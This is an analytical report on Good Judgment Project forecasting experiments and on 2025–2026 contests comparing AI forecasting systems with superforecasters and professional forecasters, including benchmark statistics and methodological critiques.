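
This replication comes from the same project and many of the same researchers, and its first two seasons overlap with the data in the 2014 paper. Returning forecasters also stayed in their old groups, so the later rows partly count the same people again. Comparing only newcomers is a cleaner test. Trained newcomers beat untrained ones by 10%, 3% and 7% in the last three seasons, with *p*-values of 0.07, 0.30 and 0.06. No single result is convincing, but the combined *p*-value is about 0.006, so the effect is probably real, though smaller than the best seasons suggest.

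The first row may also overstate the effect of training. Chang and colleagues kept only people who had answered more than 30 questions, and trained forecasters tended to answer fewer. If each condition started with about 177 people, this rule removed a third of the trained group and a seventh of the untrained group, and the people it removed were probably the least committed. The 2014 paper included nearly everyone and found a smaller effect, about 0.34, for the same season.

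In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. Forecasts based on comparison classes were the most accurate by a wide margin, and the political principles showed no benefit. This evidence is only suggestive, because people chose which principles to use, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier. Forecasters ticked the comparison-class box for 580 of 6,714 explanations.

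### The elite teams

The 60 superforecasters of the second season were the five best forecasters from each of the first season's twelve conditions, including the prediction markets. Their elite teams scored far better than everyone else, as the table of second-season scores shows. In the first week of a question, these teams were about as accurate as individuals working alone were in the last week.

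The project selected these people for their accuracy rather than at random. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, they were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and question their teammates. Their lead over ordinary teams therefore reflects their talent and motivation as well as the effects of the "superforecaster" title and their new teammates.

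Some of it must have come from the new setting. Kokotajlo reports that forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. A group picked for one year's results should therefore lose about a third of its lead the following year, because luck doesn't carry over. About 30% of superforecasters did drop out of the top 2% each year, but Mellers and colleagues found no such decline in the group's average, so something must have made up for the lost luck.

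Horowitz and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the setting by comparing people who had just qualified for an elite team with people who had just missed. The two groups were almost equally accurate in the first season, so a large gap in the second should come mainly from the invitation. They included everyone invited, even those who declined, so that keenness to join could not distort the result. The gap was 0.265 (standard error 0.035) in within-question standard deviations. On that scale, the standard deviation of average scores among the 743 forecasters was 0.29, so the invitation improved accuracy by roughly 0.9 standard deviations of forecasting skill.

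That 0.9 effect seems large compared with ordinary teamwork, probably in part because the people who just missed went back to ordinary conditions, where about half worked alone and about half had no training. Based on the second-season effects of about 0.53 for teams and 0.29 for training, these differences would account for roughly 0.4 of the 0.9. The rest could come from better teammates, greater effort or the title. Only a few dozen people qualified, so the estimate also depends on how well the statistical model describes the forecasters near the cut-off. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015), a later paper, concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", which fits this evidence.

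### Comparison with intelligence

The study of 743 forecasters gives correlations with accuracy for all three factors: 0.17 for training, 0.30 for teams and 0.22 for intelligence. If two groups are equal in size, a correlation *r* corresponds to a difference between their averages of

*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

standard deviations. This gives 0.35 for training and 0.63 for teams. An increase of one standard deviation in measured intelligence goes with an increase of 0.22 in accuracy. None of the papers makes this comparison, but their test statistics allow a check on the first two figures using nearly everyone who took part in each season.

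| Factor | 743 forecasters, both seasons | All forecasters, first season | All forecasters, second season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability training or none | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Team or alone | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One standard deviation of intelligence | 0.22 | – | – |

The experimental effects hold up, but how they compare with the effect of intelligence depends heavily on the unit used for intelligence. One standard deviation is an arbitrary choice. If we split the volunteers into a more intelligent and a less intelligent half, the halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations in intelligence and therefore by about 0.35 in accuracy, the same difference as between trained and untrained people. The fairest reading is that intelligence mattered about as much as a 45-minute lesson in this group, and less than teamwork. Mellers and colleagues reached a similar result using correlations.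 Training and teamwork together correlated with accuracy at 0.34, compared with 0.31 for intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together.

The volunteers' high test scores also affect the comparison. If their IQs had a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier illustration, a 10-point difference in IQ is associated with a difference of 0.22 standard deviations in accuracy. The gain from training then equals the difference associated with 16 IQ points, and the gain from teamwork equals that associated with 29. Correcting for errors in the intelligence test would reduce both figures by about a sixth. In a group with the full human range of ability, intelligence would account for much more of the difference in accuracy between people, and a short lesson might help more or less than it did here.

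### How much of the gain is skill

A weak forecaster in a team can copy a strong one. The team's average accuracy then improves without anyone becoming a better judge, and the first-season results suggest that copying could explain up to half of the benefit of teamwork. This matters more to someone studying what good judgement consists of than to someone who only wants accurate forecasts.

Motivation might explain both effects. Team members may work harder because others are watching, and Kokotajlo worries that training improves accuracy by getting people to take the job more seriously. The project did not give the untrained group a dummy lesson to rule this out. Scenario training is the closest substitute, since it took as long as probability training. It worked equally well in Chang and colleagues' data. In the larger sample of the 2014 paper, probability training did better, but scenario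 training still produced more than half as much benefit. Either both lessons contained good advice or some of the gain came from having any lesson at all. Trained forecasters in the fourth season spent no more time on the tournament than untrained ones (3.7 hours a week compared with 4.1), which is evidence against the second explanation.

Dropouts could bias the results if weak forecasters left some conditions more often than others. Few forecasters dropped out during a season (7% in the first and 3% in the second), but the second season began with about 40% fewer forecasters outside the prediction markets than the first. That decline could not have biased the first-season effects, which were at least as large as the later ones.

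The published statistical tests also treat teammates' scores as independent, although teammates read the same posts. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* reports about 20 teams, so the experiment has far fewer independent results than people. But if teammates' scores correlated at 0.2, the second-season test statistic for teamwork would still be about 4, well beyond what chance would produce. Mellers and colleagues (2019) report that teams beat individuals in all four years.

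### What random assignment can and cannot establish

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained forecasters or the team members were more intelligent to begin with, and the test scores confirm that they were not. Among the 743 forecasters, Raven's scores correlated at 0.02 with being trained and at −0.04 with being in a team. Training and teamwork therefore made people of the same measured intelligence noticeably more accurate. More intelligent forecasters did not consistently benefit more from the training. Chang and colleagues found only one significant interaction, in the first season, when scenario training helped the most able people slightly less. A less intelligent but better organised rival could use the same methods to close some of the gap in accuracy.

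Combined scores on the intelligence tests still predicted accuracy in all four seasons, so the experiments do not show that intelligence is unimportant. Raven's matrices had lost most of their predictive value by the third season, but numeracy and the Cognitive Reflection Test had not.

Nobody can randomly assign intelligence, so its figure of 0.22 is weaker evidence of a causal effect than the two experimental figures. Part of it may reflect education or interest in the subject, which would make the true effect smaller, but errors in the tests lower the figure. The experimental figures depend on what the project tried. A month of training might have improved forecasts much more than 45 minutes did, and no experiment has raised people's intelligence by a comparable amount and measured how their forecasts changed.

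## Records of behaviour: updating, effort and noise

The Good Judgment Project's website logged every forecast, so researchers could study the working habits of accurate forecasters as well as their test scores. How often people revised their forecasts predicted their accuracy far better than any intelligence test did. The reason is less clear, because researchers did not randomly assign forecasters to revise more or less often.

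### Updating and deliberation

Mellers and colleagues measured belief updating by the number of forecasts each of their 743 forecasters made per question. Updating correlated with accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.22 for intelligence. Deliberation time, or how long people looked at a question before forecasting, correlated with accuracy at 0.30. The number of questions attempted did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

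Forecasters who updated even a little stood out, because most people rarely did. The average was 1.58 forecasts per question, so people left at least 40% of their first answers unrevised. The project recorded deliberation time only in the second year. The paper gives the average as 3.6 minutes, but 3.6 seems to be the average of the log-transformed times.

The next table gives multiple correlations, which measure how well the best weighted combination of several factors predicts accuracy.

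| Factors | Multiple correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness | 0.31 |
| Training and teamwork | 0.34 |
| All five of the above | 0.45 |
| Updating and deliberation | 0.54 |
| All seven | 0.64 |

The paper's text gives 0.54 as the result of adding behaviour to the other factors, but its table gives that figure for behaviour alone. The table is right, because the separate correlations for updating and deliberation also imply 0.54 for behaviour alone.

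This comparison favours the measures of behaviour, because they come from the same forecasts that determined people's scores, while the intelligence tests were taken before the tournament began. An employer could use the tests to choose whom to hire, but would have to watch people at work to learn how often they update.

### The path model

Intelligent people might forecast better partly because they update their forecasts more. Mellers and colleagues examined this with a path model, a set of regressions in which a factor can affect accuracy directly or through behaviour. The strength of an indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along its path.

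Intelligence predicted updating with a coefficient of 0.34, and updating predicted accuracy with a coefficient of 0.35, which makes the indirect path from intelligence to accuracy 0.12. The direct path was 0.24, so about a third of the link between intelligence and accuracy ran through updating. For political knowledge, the share was 40%. About a third of the effect of teamwork was also indirect, split almost equally between updating and deliberation.

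These shares are correct only if the model has the causes and effects the right way round and leaves out nothing important. Mellers and colleagues offer other explanations. Intelligent and knowledgeable people may have enjoyed the tournament more and so put more effort into it. Forecasters who became absorbed in it may have learned more about politics as a result. Team members may have worked harder for the sake of the group. Random assignment shows that teamwork improved accuracy, but not how much of the improvement came from updating.

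### Keeping a forecast current

Updating also improves a score for reasons that have little to do with foresight. Each forecast stood until the person changed it, and the score for a question was the average of its daily scores. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, Himmelstein and colleagues found that average accuracy rose steadily over a question's last twelve weeks, so late revisions tend to improve a score.

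Suppose two people each give a 30% chance to an event that has 90 days to happen, and it never does. One leaves the forecast alone and scores 0.18 on the 0–2 scale. The other lowers it to 20% after a month and 10% after two, and averages 0.09. The second person's score is half the first's, even though their initial forecasts were equally good.

A comment in the forum thread *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?* objects that daily averages favour people who are willing to spend more time on the task. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other factors still predicted accuracy. The effect of updating grew when they scored only the last forecasts. Frequent updaters were therefore no better than other people at judging a new question, but their later forecasts were more accurate, which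 matters to anybody who has to act on the latest forecast.

### Small steps

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, used logs of more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from all four seasons. They focused on 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. On average, these people made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points when they revised it.

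The researchers measured how often people revised their forecasts, how far they moved each time, and how often they re-entered the same number. Someone who enters 25%, confirms it, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has made three distinct forecasts and one confirmation, with an average step of 28 points. The researchers measured these habits on half of a person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on particular questions would not create a link between habits and accuracy.

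The best forecasters made frequent, small revisions. Accuracy correlated at 0.32 with how often people updated and at 0.45 with how small their revisions were. People who updated more often than the median and in smaller steps had an average Brier score of 0.292 (lower is better), compared with 0.432 for people who updated less often and in larger steps. Of this 0.140 gap, 0.119 came from better separating events that happened from those that did not, and 0.021 came from better calibration. Confirming an old forecast took effort but was weakly associated with lower accuracy.

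Frequency and step size seem to reflect different strengths:

- **Frequent updaters** knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness, but not on fluid intelligence. They logged in more often and clicked on more news links. Their first forecasts were no better than average, and their last forecasts were much better.
- **People who moved in small steps** had higher fluid intelligence, but not more political knowledge or open-mindedness. They were no more active than others. Their advantage was largest on their first forecasts.

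Keenness could explain much of the first pattern, since people who enjoy following the news will both update more and know more. It explains the second pattern poorly. The second most likely arises because people who start close to the right answer need to change their forecasts less.

In a simulation that supports this, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions would have made scores up to 4% worse, while revisions 20–30% larger would have improved them by about 0.3%. Small revisions were a sign of good first estimates, and telling people to make smaller ones would have worsened their scores.

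Another test points to overreaction instead. If a forecaster responds correctly to evidence, the squared changes from the first forecast to the final outcome should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 30%, this is 0.21. The sum was too high by an average of 0.074 for people who made large changes, but by only 0.006 for those who made small ones. The two results are compatible, because a forecaster can move up and down too much and still finish short of where the evidence points.

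Frequent updating could also help because most questions ended with nothing having changed, so forecasters could improve their scores just by lowering their estimates of the chance of change as time ran out. Atanasov and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that ended in a change or did not depend on a deadline. The coefficient for update frequency was nearly the same on these questions (0.045, compared with 0.053 on the others), but only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them, and the result is barely significant.

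The 175 superforecasters made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by an average of 11 points per update. Within this group, smaller updates predicted greater accuracy as strongly as they did among other forecasters. More frequent updating did not predict accuracy as reliably as it did among the others, which may mean that the returns to updating diminish.

### Training and step size

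The trained forecasters in this sample changed their forecasts in steps 12% smaller than those of untrained forecasters. They also updated 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller steps accounted for 29% of the effect of training on accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%. They estimate that more frequent updating accounted for 17%, with an interval that included zero.

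Given the simulation results, smaller steps themselves are unlikely to have produced the 29%. More likely, the lesson's advice on comparison classes gave people better first estimates, which then needed smaller revisions. When the analysis controls for updating habits, training was worth about as much as 1.5 standard deviations of fluid intelligence, close to the 1.6 implied by the figures for the 743 forecasters.

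### Evidence from written explanations

Forecasters could also explain their reasoning in writing. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check more than 55,000 of these explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning, and compared the results with the forecasters' logs.

Across 990 forecasters, accuracy in the current season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the previous season, 0.57 with step size and 0.52 with forecasts per question. These figures are high partly because the researchers multiplied each person's average score by the share of questions they had answered, which builds activity into the measure.

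They also compared single forecasts with the median of the eleven most recent forecasts by other people, which removes the advantage of answering late. The correlations fell to 0.13 for past accuracy, 0.13 for step size and 0.09 for forecasts per question. Much of this fall must come from luck in single outcomes, because past accuracy lost as much predictive value as the updating habits did.

The written explanations were about as informative as the updating habits. Accurate forecasters tended to give concrete facts and to choose probabilities that matched their arguments. Inaccurate ones more often relied on gut feeling, oversimplified the problem or expressed extreme confidence. The explanations were more useful for identifying poor forecasters than for picking out the best, since accuracy rose by 0.24 within the bottom third of explanation scores and by only 0.08 within the top third.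 Avoiding recognisable mistakes seems to explain much of the gap between poor and average forecasters, but less of the gap between good and excellent ones.

### Bias, information and noise

Logs can also help explain why an intervention works. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three influences on accuracy. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much a forecaster's evidence reveals about the outcome. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, such as when a forecaster reacts to irrelevant news or turns the same vague hunch into 60% one day and 75% the next.

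In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 25% for anyone who has seen neither toss. The scores below, on the 0–1 scale, are calculated from the forecasts in the example.

| What the forecaster sees and believes | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees neither toss | Always 25% | 0.1875 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
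| Sees the first toss, but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.13 |
| Sees one real toss and one irrelevant toss, and thinks both count | 0% or 100% | 0.25 |

The last forecaster has as much information as the second but scores twice as badly, and would score better by ignoring both tosses and always answering 25%. In this example, noise worsens the score far more than a moderate bias does.

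For real events, Satopää and colleagues assume a hidden, normally distributed quantity *Z* with a variance of 1. The event happens if *Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of *Z*, called *F*. Bias is the average of *F* minus the average of *Z*. Information, γ, is the covariance of *F* and *Z*, which runs from 0 to 1. Noise is the rest of the variance of *F*, or Var(*F*) − γ. The forecaster then reports the probability Φ(*F* ÷ √(1 − γ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This would be the right answer if *F* contained no bias or noise, so Satopää and colleagues therefore assume that forecasters don't notice their own bias and noise.

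### Where the gains came from

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to yes-or-no questions, using forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. They coded "yes" to always mean a change from the status quo, which happened a little less than a fifth of the time. The table gives each estimated gain as a percentage of the first group's Brier score.

| Comparison | Total gain | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise as share of gain |
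|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained to trained | 7.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Teams: untrained to trained | 12.2% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Untrained: individuals to teams | 14.0% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Trained: individuals to teams | 17.9% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Trained teams to superforecasters | 33.3% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
| Untrained individuals to superforecasters | 46.6% | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

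Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, even though its designers meant it to reduce biases. This is less surprising given the model's definitions, in which overconfidence counts as noise and "bias" means only that probabilities are too high or too low on average. A lesson that cures overconfidence will therefore appear to reduce noise. The model also has a single level of bias for each group, so if one member always guesses high and another always guesses low, their differences count as noise.

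Teamwork reduced noise and bias and added information. Some of the noise may have fallen simply because people saw each other's forecasts. In a later paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that averaging forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

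Satopää and colleagues estimate noise at 1.02 for untrained individuals and 0.28 for superforecasters. They conclude that "discipline may matter more than creativity here," which challenges superforecasters' reputation for spotting clues that others miss. But their estimates also show a large difference in information, from 0.32 for untrained individuals to 0.60 for superforecasters, where 1 would be omniscience.

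How much credit each change receives depends on the method. The effects interact, since information is of little use to a very noisy forecaster, so the researchers average over every order in which the changes could occur. Their appendix gives an extreme example, in which a forecaster with no information and unlimited noise becomes perfectly informed and free of noise, and the Brier score falls from 0.5 to 0. If the noise is removed first, each change lowers the score by 0.25. If the information is added first, the score doesn't change until the noise is removed, so removing noise gets credit for the whole 0.5. On average, removing noise gets three quarters of the credit, although nobody could predict every event correctly without perfect information. The small share for information in the table therefore doesn't mean that information matters little.

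The model also does not account for all of the superforecasters' advantage. Their actual score was 0.08, nearly 60% lower than the 0.19 for untrained individuals, while the model accounts for a 47% reduction.

About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters were briefly more biased than ordinary trained teams, because they put too many forecasts at or near zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to come first. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% can expect to score slightly better nineteen times out of twenty and much worse once. This makes their average score worse, but it can improve their chance of coming first.

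Researchers have since applied the same model to AI forecasters, for example in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). Satopää and colleagues did not use the model to compare people with high and low intelligence, so it remains unclear whether intelligent forecasters are better informed or merely less noisy. They may be less noisy, since people with higher fluid intelligence changed their forecasts in smaller steps, and smaller steps were not associated with reading more news. If so, a group could match part of the advantage of intelligence by averaging its members' forecasts, but averaging cannot supply information that none of them has.

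## Contests between AI systems and skilled human forecasters

AI systems can enter forecasting contests alongside people, so researchers can measure the systems' accuracy directly instead of inferring it from other abilities. In mid-2025, the best systems lost heavily to professional forecasters. By late 2026, the two were about level, at least on contest questions, most of which have an answer within weeks or months.

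Most of the leading entries are language models inside a scaffold, a program that makes the models search for news, break a question into parts and combine several attempts into one probability. Start-ups such as Preseen, Mantic and FutureSearch sell forecasts from systems of this kind. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells forecasts by superforecasters. Much of the commentary on these contests comes from people with a stake in either the AI or the human forecasting business.

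### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs a test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates using regularly published figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which the institute takes from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Many of the market questions concern one-off events.

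In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best, from the company Cassi AI, had a *p*-value of 0.41. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The *p*-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These *p*-values are weak evidence of equality, because a test with too few questions also fails to detect real differences. The institute says that the margins of error overlap a lot and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

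Parity came slightly earlier than projected. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, used the trend to project parity in November 2026, with a margin of error from January 2026 to November 2027.

ForecastBench reports accuracy as an index, 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the Brier score on the 0–1 scale, adjusted for question difficulty. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems score 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special tuning score a little over 61. A forecaster who gave 68.9% to the correct side of every question would score 68.9, so both superforecasters and the best AI systems are still far from perfect.

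The AI systems reached the superforecasters' level on dataset questions first, in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. Early rankings there can be misleading. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but three of them had fallen below by April as more questions resolved. Developers have also had time to study the question templates and data sources, which were new to the superforecasters when they took part.

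The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because they often concern novel events and cannot be answered just by looking up a data series. Cassi's system now ranks above the superforecasters on these too. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that many market questions are really dataset questions. One of the institute's own example market questions is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can mostly answer from climate data.

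### A human baseline from 2024

The human forecasts in this comparison are now more than two years old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the published data, reports that 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, while AI entries have answered up to 3,076, and the two sets have no questions in common.

To compare forecasters who answered different market questions, the institute takes each forecaster's squared error and subtracts that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. (On some sites the "price" is a crowd's probability, with no money involved.) The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 questions, against 0.1003 for the market, so they beat it by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions. Its lead over the superforecasters is therefore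 0.0047, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.017 on each figure.

The published index can give a false impression of change. It adds back the average error of the market price across all resolved questions. That error rose by 37% between April and August, so the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 even though their forecasts and questions stayed the same. But AI systems did improve over those months. The best AI score in April was 75.8, which corresponds to forecasts slightly worse than the market price.

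Good Judgment makes a stronger objection about how the superforecasters worked. They mostly worked alone, hardly updated their forecasts and, according to the company's April article, had to answer many questions in little time. An average of about eight people answered each question, compared with the company's usual 16 or more. The Good Judgment Project's experiments on teamwork support this objection.

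The design also favours the humans by comparing one AI system with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's typical member. A reader raises this objection in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. A system that matched the median would therefore be ahead of most individual superforecasters. The objection matters less for entries like Cassi's, which also combine the forecasts of several models.

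The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts. Alexander, who had talked to people at the institute, still cited the July comparison in late November in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). A new round would remove the problem of the comparison's age, but it may not measure unaided human judgement. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis.

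### Copying the market price

Each market question in ForecastBench includes the source website's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A system can get a respectable score by repeating that price. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment quotes the institute's finding that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

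A forecaster can agree closely with the market without copying it, because half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would probably end up nearby. But the price clearly helps. The institute ran its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus calculates that the price raised their median index from 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%, to 68.1. They would still have done better, at 70.9, by copying the price exactly.

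The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mentioned them in their written explanations. A fair comparison therefore measures how much each side improved on those prices. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. After a correction for running so many tests, none was significantly more accurate. Without the correction, at the usual 5% threshold, about one in forty forecasters who exactly match the market would appear to beat it by luck.

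The test compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price that forecasters were shown. The due-date price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so the test is too harsh on forecasters who saw only the older price. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 75% scored no better than the older price and 88% no better than the newer one.

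Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to passing, with uncorrected *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that it is fair to leave out the correction for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for its high score on largely the same data.

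A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still add information to the market price. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that the information general-purpose models add to the price has stayed near zero, even as the models grew. Superforecasters added about ten times the study's threshold, though only one round of human data was available. Specialised systems may do better. In *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, Flahavan describes a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater that was less accurate than the market on its own but, when combined with the market price, was more accurate than the price alone.

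The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with both the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. It limited the information available to the AI so that the system could not look up the outcomes. Good Judgment reports that the AI matched the market and that the superforecasters did better than both. According to the system's own explanation of one 2026 forecast, it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

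The results of this test fit the suspicion that AI forecasters follow the market, but the test is small. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers not much more than a dozen decisions, many of them easy to predict. Good Judgment's main example is September 2025, when its superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, the market put it in the low 90s and the AI at one point put it below 90%. The cut happened, but one success of this kind is little evidence of better judgement. On the 0–1 scale, a forecast of 100% scores only 0.0064 better than a forecast of 92% when the event occurs, and it gets the worst possible score when the event does not occur.

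### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest called FutureEval that avoids several of these problems. Professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions at about the same time, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 contest, in which 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chose for their past accuracy, answered 99 of these questions, on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol.

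The main comparison is between a team of ten bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot cannot qualify through luck on the questions used in the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals have three days per question and can read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots have only the last hour and a half, though an AI system can do a lot of research in that time.

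The score on each question is 100 × ln(*b* ÷ *h*), where *b* is the probability the bots gave to what happened and *h* is the probability the humans gave to it. If the humans gave 80% and the bots 79%, the bots score −1.26. The last column of the table shows each season's average converted back into probabilities.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the professionals' |
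|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.3% lower |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its approximate interval is calculated from the reported *p*-value of 0.935. The professionals have won every season, but their last two wins are well within the range of chance. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large margins of victory as evidence that humans were still ahead. The spring results then showed that the margin had almost disappeared.

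The change since 2025 is too large to be luck, because the intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 are far from overlapping. The spring interval is less than half as wide despite a similar number of questions, which suggests that the two teams' forecasts had become much more alike. The small further gain between spring and summer could easily be chance (*p* = 0.784).

An average near zero can hide differences between the teams. According to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If both teams were equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would occur in about one contest in a hundred. The bots led on questions that asked for a number and trailed on the rest, though there were few questions of each type.

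Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four of the ten did, and professionals held six of the top ten places. Combining forecasts probably helps the bots more, because the professionals have already read each other's views while the bots work separately. In spring, the leading bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

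### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions a season. In summer 2025, Mantic's system became the first bot to reach the top ten, finishing eighth out of 549 in the version of the rankings given in a news article on Guild of Scientific Troubadours. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's system came third.

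Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On 20 August, while the contest was still running, de Neufville found the bot laertes in first place with 661 points and the best human second with 621. Bots held five of the top ten places. In November, Alexander listed the Cup among contests where AI now equals or beats top human performance.

Luck strongly influences who finishes near the top. When Alexander checked the summer rankings in July, only two people and two bots from spring's top ten were in the top ten again. Another Preseen bot that had done well in spring had fallen to 40th.

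The FutureEval data give a rough idea of how large this influence is. Individual professionals' average scores over 99 questions had margins of error of about 6 to 8 points. With only 50 questions, those margins would grow to roughly 8.5 to 11.5 points, which is more than the 6.7-point gap between the best and worst of the ten professionals. A contest of this length can separate good forecasters from poor ones, but it gives little evidence about which of two excellent forecasters is better.

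A high rank in the Cup also depends on who else takes part. Most contestants are amateurs, and many answer only a few questions, which limits the points they can earn. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus summary, reports that a simple bot the company built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%. But among contestants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it came 33rd out of 54, below the middle.

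Some bot makers point to trading profits instead of rankings. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Profits like these reflect speed and volume as well as accuracy. Alexander notes that a person may need hours to find and analyse one badly priced market, while an AI can bet on hundreds in a week.

### What parity means

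Parity in these contests means the best AI systems and the best human forecasters score too closely to tell which is better from the available questions. The summer FutureEval result is consistent with the bots giving the actual outcome about 6% more probability than the professionals did, or about 6% less. No contest has yet shown an AI system to be clearly better than top human forecasters across a broad set of questions, and no 2026 result shows the best systems to be clearly worse.

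The word applies only to a small group of specialised systems. Most ForecastBench entries are less accurate than the market price, and in Harford's figures language models without a scaffold still performed close to the level of ordinary people. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised ones, so this gap may close soon.

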